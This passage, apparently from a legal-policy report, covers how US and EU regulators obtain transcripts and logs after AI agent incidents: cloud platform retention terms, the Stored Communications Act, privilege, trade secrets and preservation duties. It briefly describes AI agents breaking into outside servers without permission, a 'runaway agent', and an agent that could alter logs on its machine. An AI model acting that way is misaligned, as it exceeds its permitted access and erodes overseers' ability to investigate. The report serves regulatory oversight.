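| Conversations with its model on a cloud platform | Depends on the platform and the model | The customer, and sometimes the platform |
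| Conversations of customers who opted out of data retention | Usually nothing exists to produce | The customer |
| Use of an openly released model by strangers | No | Whoever runs the model |

### The developer's own files

A developer that keeps test transcripts in cloud storage must produce them just as if it stored them on its own premises. It can open, copy and delete the files whenever it likes, so it controls them under either test of control.

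The bigger danger is losing the records, because rented machines often have temporary disks that the cloud provider wipes when the customer shuts the machine down. An engineer who stops a cluster to contain a runaway agent could erase the agent's local logs within minutes. The developer should copy those disks before shutting the machines down, if it can do so safely.

### The cloud provider's own logs

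Cloud providers let customers record activity in their own accounts, such as who created a machine and which internet addresses it contacted. Amazon Web Services (AWS) automatically keeps a 90-day history of account changes, but customers must turn on network traffic logging. Any logs a customer collects this way are its own files.

The provider also keeps records for its own use, including records of hardware faults, network traffic, staff access to machines, and complaints about customers. These records could be valuable after a breakout. An agent with administrator control of a rented machine could alter the logs on that machine, but it normally could not reach the provider's. Anyone the agent attacked may also have complained to the provider, because the attack came from one of the provider's internet addresses.

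A standard cloud contract is unlikely to entitle the developer to these records, so the developer usually would not control them under the legal-right test. A large customer might still get them by asking during an emergency, which could satisfy the practical-ability test. The FTC can instead demand them from the cloud provider, within the limits of federal privacy law.

In January 2024 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to three cloud companies, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, and to Anthropic and OpenAI, about their investments and partnerships. It asked for senior managers' documents on the use of cloud computing in generative AI products, but not for logs or customers' data.

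### Conversations on a cloud platform

A business can use a developer's model through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry, often without dealing with the developer. For many models the platform keeps no prompts or outputs (what the customer sends and what the model returns), but the most capable models are an exception. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required at least 30 days' retention for its Mythos and Fable models on every platform. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that this is because some attacks become visible only across many requests.

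The table gives the platforms' terms as of November 2026, for customers without a special exemption.

| Platform and model | What someone keeps | Who holds it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All prompts and outputs, up to 30 days | AWS | AWS staff, if software flags the traffic |
| Bedrock: OpenAI's closed models | Flagged prompts and outputs, up to 30 days | AWS | Automated checks |
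| Google: most Gemini models | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Google | Google staff |
| Google: Claude Fable and Mythos, and several GPT models | All prompts and outputs, up to 30 days | Google, with some sharing | Google staff for flagged prompts; Google's and the developer's software |
| Foundry: Claude Fable and Mythos | All prompts and outputs, at least 30 days | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers, if software flags the content |
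| Foundry: OpenAI's models | A sample of flagged prompts and outputs | Microsoft | Microsoft reviewers |

AWS does not share the material retained on Bedrock with the model's developer, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. If the FTC asked Anthropic for a Bedrock conversation, Anthropic could truthfully reply that it had no copy. The FTC might argue that Anthropic could get one, since Anthropic made retention a condition of selling the model there. But AWS has promised its customers not to share the material, so a judge would probably reject that argument unless a private contract with AWS gave Anthropic access.

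AWS also sells a separate product called Claude Platform on AWS, for which Anthropic handles the retained data. So two customers could both pay AWS for the same Claude model and have their conversations held by different companies. An investigator needs to know which product a customer used before deciding whom to ask for the records.

Google's arrangement is less clear. Customers must agree to share data with Anthropic before they can use Claude Fable 5, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Anthropic says in its guidance that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both would be true if Anthropic's monitoring software reads logs on Google's servers. Anthropic's control of the records would then depend on whether its staff can open a conversation or only run automated checks on it.

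On Microsoft Foundry, who must produce the records depends on the model's developer. Anthropic operates all the Claude models there, and Microsoft names Anthropic as the data processor, the company that handles data on customers' behalf. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that some smaller models run on Microsoft's infrastructure and that Anthropic stores their retained content there. Anthropic would still have to produce that content because it operates the service and reviews flagged content. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft does the monitoring and keeps the flagged samples, so the FTC would have to ask Microsoft for them.

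These terms change quickly, so a regulator needs the ones that applied on the day of the incident. In early June, AWS told customers that Bedrock did not store their prompts or outputs. When Claude Fable 5 arrived that month, customers using it had to let AWS keep their data and share it with Anthropic. By November, AWS had stopped sharing the data and was doing the reviews itself, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Even current pages can be out of date. AWS's pages name Fable 5 and 5.1 as the models with this rule, while Anthropic's *Covered Models* adds Fable 5.2, which Anthropic designated on 9 November.

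The customer may have the fullest record. Google Cloud, for example, says its customers can save samples of their requests and the model's replies to their own database.

### Customers who opted out of data retention

Some businesses have what is usually called a zero data retention agreement, under which the developer or platform does not store their prompts and outputs. A developer cannot produce a conversation it never stored, but it should check the agreement's exceptions before answering that it has no records.

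OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it. Approved customers can have their content excluded from these logs. But OpenAI may still keep images that look like child sexual abuse material, and some features, including stored conversations and uploaded files, keep content until the customer deletes it. OpenAI can also withdraw the exemption for particular models and customers, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. It keeps account, usage and billing data regardless, so it can often show when a customer used a model and how much.

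Anthropic is moving some customers to another arrangement, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, in which a business can keep the monitoring logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses the logs and sends any warnings to the customer, without requiring review by Anthropic's staff. One customer quoted in the announcement said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

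The CID statute also uses the word "custody", and a lawyer for Anthropic would point that out. The FTC could reply that software able to read every log gives Anthropic some control over the logs. That argument seems weak if the customer decides who has access and can withdraw it. In practice the FTC would send its demand to the customer, which might be a bank with its own regulators.

The arrangement began rolling out in the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable models with zero data retention, an option that lasts until 31 December 2026 on Bedrock. The developer therefore has no transcripts from these customers to search for incidents.

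### Openly released models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without telling the developer. OpenAI has released several, including gpt-oss-120b. If someone runs that model on their own computer and uses it to break into a company's network, OpenAI will have no transcript, but it would still have to produce its own records about the model, such as pre-release tests and complaints it received.

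A transcript exists only if the person running the model saved one, so the regulator must first find that person. The victim's logs may contain the internet address the attack came from. If the address belongs to a cloud provider, the provider can match it to an account and a payment method, which is often enough to identify the customer.

Some platforms also host open models. AWS keeps abuse-monitoring copies of traffic to OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock, but not to the open model gpt-oss-120b. A developer that sells access to its own open model must treat those conversations the same way as conversations with any other model it runs.

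### Asking the cloud provider directly

A US federal law of 1986, the Stored Communications Act, limits what online services may disclose about their customers. It covers services that carry messages for the public and services that store or process data for the public, which probably includes most cloud providers. They may not volunteer a customer's content, with exceptions such as the customer's consent or an emergency that threatens someone's life. The Act then sets out what a government agency needs in order to compel disclosure:

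| What the agency wants | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, session times, assigned internet addresses | A subpoena under a federal or state statute |
| Other records about the customer's use of the service | The customer's consent, a warrant, or a court order for a criminal investigation |
| Contents that the service stores or processes for a customer | A warrant; or a subpoena or court order, with prior notice to the customer |
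| Messages that a communications service has stored for 180 days or less | A warrant |

The subpoena option for contents is of limited use in practice. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches protects email stored with a provider, even though the Act allowed the government to get some of it without a warrant. Prosecutors have generally used warrants since then. The FTC conducts civil investigations and cannot apply for a criminal warrant, so it usually needs the customer to hand over the contents or consent to their release.

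The limits could also affect AI developers. A chatbot might count as a service that processes data for the public, but the protection for such services applies only if the company is not allowed to look at the contents for other purposes. Many developers review conversations for abuse or use them for training, and courts have not settled whether chatbots qualify.

The FTC's 2025 order to chatbot companies left recipients to work out what the federal privacy law allowed them to disclose. The FTC told them that it sought nothing the law bars from disclosure, and that a company covered by the law should not divulge customers' communications beyond what the order specifically requested. This was less of a problem for those companies because the order mostly did not ask for whole conversations. A developer asked for full transcripts should raise the question with FTC lawyers before producing anything.

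The CLOUD Act, passed in March 2018, requires a provider covered by the Stored Communications Act to preserve or disclose data in its possession, custody or control, whether or not the data is in the United States. When Congress passed it, the Supreme Court had before it a dispute over Microsoft's refusal to hand over emails stored on a server in Dublin. The requirement matters on Bedrock because AWS may store retained prompts in another region if the customer lets the platform process requests there.

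The CLOUD Act did not give the FTC a new power to obtain contents, so the agency must still meet the requirements of the Stored Communications Act. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) presents the Act as a tool for investigating serious crime. A provider's disclosure may also conflict with European data protection law, which restricts giving personal data to foreign authorities unless an international agreement or another legal ground allows it.

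It is usually better to ask the customer for records before asking the cloud provider. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Seeking Enterprise Customer Data Held by Cloud Service Providers* (2017) advises prosecutors to do this when it is practical and will not compromise the investigation, two conditions quoted in Data Privacy + Security Insider (2018). The advice is for criminal prosecutors and does not bind the FTC, but the reasons for it still apply there. The customer knows where its records are, has the keys to any encrypted files, and can have its lawyers remove privileged material.

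The EU has a similar rule for criminal cases. Its e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026 and lets judicial authorities in one member state order a provider in another to produce data. They must normally address the order to the company that decides how the data is used. They may address it to that company's cloud provider only if they cannot identify the company or if approaching it might harm the investigation.

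### "To the extent such logs are under their control"

The EU's AI Act addresses logs directly only for high-risk AI systems. Article 19 requires the maker of such a system to keep its automatic logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 26 applies the same wording to deployers, the businesses that use the system. Under Article 21, national authorities can ask the maker for access only to the logs it controls.

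The Act does not define control. Suppose a recruitment company builds screening software on Claude Fable 5.1 and runs it through Bedrock. If the software saves each applicant's score to the company's database, that log is clearly under the company's control. But the company may have no duty to preserve the prompts and outputs that AWS keeps for abuse monitoring, because it cannot necessarily retrieve them. If it relied on them as its only log, it would have about one month of records instead of the required six.

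The company could argue that Article 19's wording excuses it from keeping anything that only the platform holds. But Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. A company that left all the recording to a platform it could not access might comply with Article 19 and still breach Article 12.

These duties have not started. According to the Future of Life Institute's text of the July 2026 amendments, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

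### How financial regulators closed the gap

Financial regulators had the same problem years earlier, when brokers and banks began to store their records with outside firms. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep specified records, including business communications. If an outside company keeps these records for a broker, paragraph (i) requires the company to file a signed undertaking with the SEC. In it, the company acknowledges that the records belong to the broker and promises to surrender them when the broker asks, to let the SEC examine them, and to supply copies. The broker remains responsible for the records.

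Cloud providers found the promise hard to make because they often cannot read what their customers store. In 2022 the SEC added an alternative for brokers that can access their own records without the provider's help. Under this alternative, the provider promises to help the SEC get access as far as the provider can, and not to obstruct the SEC's access.

A similar undertaking would settle most arguments about an AI developer's control of records before any incident occurred, because a testing firm or cloud platform would already have agreed that certain records belonged to the developer and that a regulator could see them. But Rule 17a-4 works because the SEC first decided which records brokers must keep. No US federal rule does that for AI developers, so there would be few required records for an undertaking to cover.

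The EU went further with its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. When banks and other financial firms buy technology that supports critical or important functions, the contract must give them and their regulators the right to inspect and audit the supplier. EU financial authorities also directly supervise the most important technology suppliers. In November 2025 they named 19, including the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

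The supervisors can inspect these suppliers, demand documents from them, issue recommendations, and impose daily penalties of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. These powers are designed to prevent failures that could disrupt the financial system, not to collect one customer's conversations with a chatbot. A regulator that wanted a bank's AI transcripts would still start with the bank.

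### Should cloud providers keep records for AI regulators?

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that large providers of computing power help governments regulate AI, partly by keeping records. Providers would record who their customers are and how they use computing power, such as the number and type of chips, the hours, and whether the work looks like training a model. The paper argues that providers can collect much of this without reading customers' code or data, because they already need some of it for billing.

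Regulators could use such records to test a developer's claims. Suppose a developer tells California that it trained a model below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its cloud provider's records show 20,000 chips running for 60 days. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the cluster could have performed about 1.04 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold. But training runs use chips well below their maximum speed, and at 40% of that speed the total would be about 4 × 10²⁵, which is under the threshold. The records would justify asking for the developer's training logs, but they would not prove its claim false.

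Developers could avoid the system by splitting work between providers, using foreign ones or buying their own chips. Google owns its data centres, so it would be reporting on itself for its own models. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Google also competes with it. Cloud customers might reasonably worry about rivals studying their training plans. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the risks of evasion and loss of privacy, and therefore favour limited, mostly technical records.

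The proposal would do little for investigations like the FTC's current one. A break-in by an agent needs very little computing power, and a record of chip hours cannot show which server the agent entered. The provider's network records might show that, but providers create those through ordinary security work.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report some of those customers' large training runs, but it does not appear to have made the rule final. The department's more recent rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

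A data-centre operator needs records of who its customers are, who owns them, and how much computing power they buy. The general export regulations already require companies to keep records of controlled transactions, including contracts and correspondence, for five years. A rule about who may use chips gives an operator no obvious reason to keep prompts, outputs or agent logs.

### Getting one transcript

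Suppose a shipping company builds an agent on Claude Fable 5.1 and runs it through Amazon Bedrock. On 3 November 2026 the agent logs in to a supplier's server without permission. The supplier complains, and on 20 November the FTC sends Anthropic a civil investigative demand (CID) for the transcript.

Anthropic does not have the transcript. AWS has a copy, but only for up to 30 days, so it will be gone by 3 December. Under the FTC's rules, Anthropic's lawyers may not have to meet FTC staff until 4 December. If the FTC first learned about the AWS copy at a meeting that day, the copy would have been gone for at least a day.

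The FTC could avoid this by also writing to AWS on 20 November. Section 2703(f) of the Stored Communications Act requires a covered provider to preserve the records it has for 90 days when a government agency asks. AWS would then have to keep the copy until 18 February 2027, and the FTC could extend that by another 90 days. The FTC needs no warrant because AWS only has to keep the copy, not hand it over.

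The next demand should go to the shipping company, which must produce whatever it saved. Its software probably saved the agent's instructions, the model's replies, and the result of each command. These records could be more useful than AWS's copy, since the model only writes commands and the company's software runs them.

If the company saved nothing, AWS's copy becomes essential, but the company may be unable to download it. The FTC could ask the company to consent to its release. Consent lifts the Act's ban on disclosure, and the FTC could then use a demand to compel AWS to produce the copy. If the company refused to consent, the FTC could ask a judge to order it to cooperate, or refer the matter to prosecutors, who can apply for a warrant.

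The European Commission would have fewer options, because it could send an Article 91 request only to Anthropic, which could do little more than explain where the transcript was.

The same incident would have gone differently with another product:

| Where the agent ran | Who has a copy besides the customer | Where the FTC should write first |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 on Bedrock | AWS, until 3 December | AWS, to preserve it; then the customer |
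| Fable 5.1 on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, for at least 30 days | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.1 on Google's platform | Google, and possibly Anthropic | Both, to preserve it; then the customer |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock, standard settings | Nobody | The customer |
| gpt-oss-120b on rented servers | Nobody, unless the customer stored its logs there | The customer |

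## What may a developer withhold, and what if records are gone?

A developer may withhold privileged material, which is confidential legal advice and lawyers' preparation for litigation. It must produce almost everything else that a demand covers, though it can often negotiate the form in which it produces the records. If a record no longer exists, the question is whether the developer should have kept it. No court appears to have ruled on privilege or lost records in a regulator's investigation of an AI agent, so most of the rulings below come from data breaches, competition cases and private lawsuits.

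| Material | Response to the FTC | Response to the European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer's memo on whether a break-in was illegal | Withhold it and list it in a log | Probably withhold it if an independent European lawyer wrote it; otherwise uncertain |
| Transcripts, network logs and incident tickets | Produce | Produce |
| Trade secrets, such as training methods | Produce, under confidentiality rules | Produce, and be ready to justify each claim of confidentiality |
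| Users' conversations | Produce what federal privacy law allows, often without identifying details | Produce what is necessary, within data protection law |
| Weapons instructions in test transcripts | Produce, unless staff agree to redactions or a safer form of delivery | The same |

### Privilege and the log

The FTC's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023), let a company withhold material that is privileged, that lawyers prepared for litigation, or that a statute exempts. By the production date, the company must send the FTC a detailed log of what it withheld, attested by the lawyer responsible for the review. For each document, the log normally gives the title and file name, the date, the authors and recipients, and the facts that support the claim. FTC staff must be able to assess each claim from the log without seeing the protected material.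 A company that provides too little detail may lose the claim.

If a developer withheld 3,000 emails and each log entry took five minutes, the log would take 250 hours to write. The developer and FTC staff can agree on a simpler log when they meet.

The log can also be revealing. If the invented developer withheld a file called "Agent access to outside server: legal exposure", dated 12 June, the FTC would not see the advice, but it would learn from the log that the company's lawyers had heard about the break-in by that date.

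A company may withhold only as much of a document as it needs to protect the privilege. If an engineer's email about the break-in ends with a paragraph of legal advice, the company must produce the rest of the email.

A company that produces a privileged document by mistake keeps its privilege if it took reasonable steps to prevent the mistake and acted promptly to correct it. FTC staff must then return or destroy the document, or set it aside until a judge rules on the privilege claim.

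Deliberate disclosure is riskier because it can also expose undisclosed material on the same subject. A developer that publishes its lawyers' conclusion that no employee ignored a warning may have to hand over the lawyers' interview notes if fairness requires considering the two together.

### When lawyers run the incident investigation

Companies often have lawyers direct the investigation of a serious incident, partly so that privilege will cover it. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege can protect what employees tell their company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. The FTC usually can't get a lawyer's notes of an interview with the engineer on call, but it can question the engineer. The transcripts, logs and network settings existed before the lawyers got involved, and sending a copy to a lawyer does not make them privileged.

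It is harder to say whether a developer may withhold a report that explains what went wrong. After a 2019 data breach, the bank Capital One had its law firm hire the security company Mandiant to investigate. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing it. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, had first paid for the report from a business budget, and had shared it with about 50 employees and four regulators. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit.

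The retailer Target did better after its 2013 breach because it ran two investigations, one to establish what had happened for ordinary business purposes and one to help its lawyers give advice. In 2015 a court let Target withhold most of the material from the second investigation.

An AI developer could struggle to claim privilege over its only account of an incident. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have promised to record the root cause of each serious incident, and engineers need that information to repair the test environment, so a judge could easily conclude that the developer would have written the report anyway. Its lawyers would be safer keeping a factual report, which they expect to hand over, separate from a memo on legal liability.

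Whether privilege covers an internal investigation can also depend on where the court is. In Washington, D.C., privilege can apply if obtaining legal advice was one of the investigation's significant purposes. The Ninth Circuit, which includes San Francisco, asks whether legal advice was the primary purpose, which is harder to show for a report that engineers also used.

The AI Act's article on requests for information does not mention legal privilege. In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice protects a company's communications about its defence with independent lawyers qualified in Europe. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the court confirmed that this protection does not cover in-house lawyers. If the Commission applied the same rule under the AI Act, a memo by a developer's in-house lawyers in San Francisco could be privileged in the United States but not in the EU.

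EU law gives companies a limited right not to incriminate themselves. Under *Orkem* (1989), another competition case, a company must answer factual questions and hand over existing documents, but the Commission cannot force it to admit a violation. A developer would therefore have to say how many incidents it found, but it could probably refuse to answer a question that assumed it had broken the Act. American companies have no right against self-incrimination, although individual employees do.

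### Trade secrets

The FTC does not accept trade secrecy as a ground for withholding material. A company must produce its non-privileged material without redactions unless the demand's instructions allow otherwise.

In return, material that the FTC obtains by compulsory demand is exempt under federal law from public records requests. The FTC can still share it with state attorneys general and other law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential. The agency can also give the material to congressional committees and use it in court, where the company may ask the judge to seal it. A developer that explains its monitoring system to the FTC should therefore assume that a state investigator may read the explanation.

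Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code, to request only data that is strictly necessary, and to delete the data when it no longer needs it. After the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, Article 9 of the European Commission's implementing regulation lets it set a deadline for a company to do three things:

1. justify its claim of confidentiality for each document, or part of one;
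2. supply a version with the confidential parts redacted;
3. describe each redaction briefly.

If the company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If officials reject a claim, the company has one week to object. The Commission can then issue a reasoned decision and disclose the information, but it must wait at least a week after notifying the company.

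These rules matter most to companies whose documents end up in another company's case. If the Commission opened proceedings against OpenAI and had relevant documents from Anthropic, OpenAI would normally see redacted versions. A small group of OpenAI's outside lawyers and technical experts could read the full documents but could not share them with OpenAI. The Commission can withhold documents even from that group if disclosure would do more harm than good.

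### Users' conversations and dangerous content

Privacy rarely excuses a company from producing users' conversations, but it can affect how many the company produces and in what form. The fullest example comes from private litigation, not a regulator's demand. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their AI products. Other publishers and authors have brought similar cases, and one federal court in New York is handling them together.

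The publishers asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations, partly to see how often the chatbot reproduced their articles. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers agreed. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, according to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the proposal, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

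OpenAI's defence is fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. Wang found that even conversations without any of the publishers' text were relevant to that defence, because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the original articles.

Stein accepted that users had a "sincere" interest in privacy. He thought three safeguards protected it well enough: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of conversations, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted use of the material. He also distinguished the case from one about wiretapped phone calls, because ChatGPT's users had chosen to send their messages to OpenAI.

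A regulator could make a similar argument for a broad sample. If the FTC wanted to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, it would need the harmless conversations as well as the harmful ones.

OpenAI removed too much when it first tried to strip identifying details from the 20 million conversations. It used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation, according to the publishers' July brief (News Plaintiffs, 2026). At a January hearing, Wang described the data as unusable, and a week later OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions.

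In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Identifying details must be removed from these conversations too, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI copyright cases.

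An 18-year-old ChatGPT user shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. In a California lawsuit over the shootings, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December to keep the killer's ChatGPT conversations sealed in the court file. She let OpenAI redact only one name and passages of practical guidance on making explosives or other weapons, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

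Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applied to ChatGPT in this context, according to HeadTopics' *Judge Orders Release of ChatGPT Logs in Tumbler Ridge Shooting Case*. Her order concerns public access, so it does not settle what a regulator may demand, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the Act bars disclosure of chatbot conversations.

The FTC's rules have no general exemption for dangerous content. A developer whose test transcripts contain working attack code or instructions for making a pathogen could ask staff to accept redacted copies, or to view the originals on a secure computer. Staff may well agree, since the FTC rarely needs the code or instructions themselves to judge whether the developer's safeguards worked.

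### Contesting a demand

Negotiation is usually the quickest way to narrow an FTC demand. Under the agency's rules, only certain senior officials, such as a bureau's associate directors, can approve a change, and they must do so in writing. An email from the lawyer handling the case may not be enough.

If talks fail, the developer can petition the Commission to limit or quash (cancel) the demand. For example, if a civil investigative demand (CID) arrives on 1 October with a return date in November, the developer must meet staff by 15 October and file its petition by 21 October, unless it gets extensions. The Commission then has until 30 November to rule.

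The petition may contain no more than 5,000 words, and the Commission will normally consider only issues that the developer raised with staff. Petitions and the Commission's rulings go on the public record, except for any parts given confidential treatment, so a developer whose investigation is still secret may choose to comply with a burdensome demand rather than petition.

A developer that loses its petition to the FTC can still refuse to comply and wait for the FTC to go to court. Skipping the petition is risky because judges have generally declined to hear objections that a company did not first raise with the Commission. The judge would apply the lenient *Morton Salt* test, under which the demand must be within the agency's authority, clear and relevant. In that 1950 case, the FTC had ordered salt producers to report on how they were obeying an earlier order. The Supreme Court allowed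 this and wrote that an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

An AI developer's best objection under *Morton Salt* would probably be relevance. If the FTC were investigating break-ins by agents and asked for every document about a model's design, the developer could argue that most of them are unrelated to the break-ins. The argument that no one has proved a violation would fail.

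In the EU, a developer can object that information is unnecessary for assessing its compliance or that the burden is disproportionate to the needs of the inquiry. Meta's competition case showed that courts give the Commission wide discretion over what is necessary. The proportionality objection may be more useful against very large requests. Anthropic's own search covered 481 million transcripts, so a request for all of them would be easy to challenge if a smaller set could answer the Commission's question.

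The Commission can also lose in court if it describes a suspected violation too vaguely. The Court of Justice cancelled a long request for information in a competition case, *HeidelbergCement* (2016), for this reason. An AI Act request must state its purpose, so a developer that receives a vague one should ask in writing what the Commission is investigating.

### When the duty to keep records starts

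In the United States, a company's duty to preserve records can start before anyone demands them. A federal judge in New York explained in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003) that a company that reasonably expects litigation must suspend routine deletion and issue a "litigation hold," an instruction to keep everything relevant.

When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, the developer's duty to preserve records probably starts no later than when its staff learn of the break-in. For OpenAI, that was 20 July 2026, almost three months before the FTC's demand. A developer that waited for the demand could have lost many logs that are kept for only 30 days.

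The duty to preserve records may not cover an incident that no one has noticed. Anthropic discovered its January break-in about seven months later. If logs of the break-in had been erased on a routine schedule in April, Anthropic would probably not have broken any general duty to preserve them. State AI laws would not help much, since their retention periods cover published documents and audit reports, not logs. A developer can keep the records of its riskiest tests for longer than the law requires, but it has to decide to do so before it knows which tests went wrong.

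Under the FTC's rules, a company's duty to preserve records for an FTC investigation lapses 12 months after staff last wrote to the company or its lawyer, even if the FTC has not told the company that the investigation is closed. The duty may already have lapsed in the FTC's 2023 inquiry into OpenAI, depending on when staff last wrote. But a company must still keep records it needs for other investigations or lawsuits.

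### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times case also shows that preserving records can conflict with automatic deletion and promises to users. OpenAI had told ChatGPT users that it would normally erase deleted chats within 30 days. In January 2024, about four weeks after suing, the Times asked OpenAI to preserve its models' output.

A year later, the publishers asked the court to order this. OpenAI replied that it had no technology to keep only the conversations that mentioned the publishers' work. On 13 May 2025, Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied to future deletions and covered the conversations of vast numbers of people unconnected to the lawsuit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly opposed it as an invasion of users' privacy.

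OpenAI's continuing duty under the preservation order ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement set out in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). It also had to keep preserving the output of certain agreed accounts. OpenAI told users in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that it no longer had to keep new conversations indefinitely.

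The publishers now want the court to punish OpenAI. In their July 2026 brief, they allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued and kept deleting some after the May order. They say it had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample of 20 million because the originals were gone, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They also allege that OpenAI searched its logs for their articles while telling the court that it had no tool for such searches.

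These are one side's claims. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*). In August, OpenAI told the court that it had neither violated the order nor misrepresented its ability to search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The judges do not appear to have ruled on the sanctions motion as of early December 2026. In early November, both sides were also still waiting for a ruling on the main fair use question (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

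Whatever the court decides, a developer should be careful about telling a regulator that it cannot search or separate its records. Before it says so, its lawyers need to know whether its engineers have built even a rough tool that can. A developer that can set aside a narrow set of conversations early also has a better chance of avoiding an order to keep everything.

The order covered only data that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted, so it did not apply to conversations the company never stored, such as those of business customers with zero data retention agreements.

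### Disappearing messages

Staff chat can disappear even faster than transcripts. Apps such as Signal can erase messages after a set time, and a litigation hold fails if no one turns that feature off. In January 2024, the FTC and the US Justice Department announced that their preservation letters and demands would mention such apps.

The FTC had already won a ruling on deleted messages in *FTC v. Noland*, a case about an alleged pyramid scheme. The people running the business switched to Signal with automatic deletion soon after learning of the FTC's investigation, and they deleted the app before handing over their phones. In 2021 a federal judge in Arizona allowed the court to infer that the lost messages would have hurt their defence.

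xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI and Apple over the integration of ChatGPT into Apple's products. In a February 2026 motion, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of destroying evidence. xAI's former finance chief swore in support that senior leaders discussed business almost entirely on Signal, and that Musk set the messages between the two of them to disappear within a week. He now works for OpenAI, which is a reason for caution. He also recalled that xAI never told him to preserve anything for its earlier lawsuit against OpenAI, which was pending the whole time he worked there.

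The European Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), an American maker of scents and flavourings, €15.9 million in June 2024 because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. The employee deleted them during a 2023 inspection over a suspected cartel, after learning that the officials had arrived. The Commission noticed the deletion and recovered the messages. It halved the fine because IFF admitted the deletion and helped with the recovery.

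The IFF case arose under competition law, which allows the Commission to fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for obstructing an inspection. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models do not allow officials to inspect a developer's offices. But if an employee deleted messages that the Commission had requested and the developer's answer left them out, the Commission could treat the answer as incomplete and fine the developer up to 3% of its turnover.

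### What happens when records cannot be recovered

In US federal lawsuits, Rule 37(e) governs the loss of electronic records. It applies only if a company should have kept the records, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace them. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may do what is necessary to repair the harm, such as allowing more testimony. The judge may tell a jury to assume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company, or decide the whole case against it, only if the company intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

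Rule 37(e) generally does not apply during an FTC investigation because there is no lawsuit yet, but deletions at that stage can count against the company if the FTC sues later, as they did in *Noland*. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime under 18 U.S.C. § 1519, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and the law can apply to records destroyed before the investigation starts.

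A developer that finds a gap in its records should therefore ask its testing firm, its cloud provider and the victim for their logs before it answers. Running the test again is a poor substitute because a model can act differently each time. A new transcript might show that the model can break in, but not what it did in June.

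## What does the person who signs the response vouch for?

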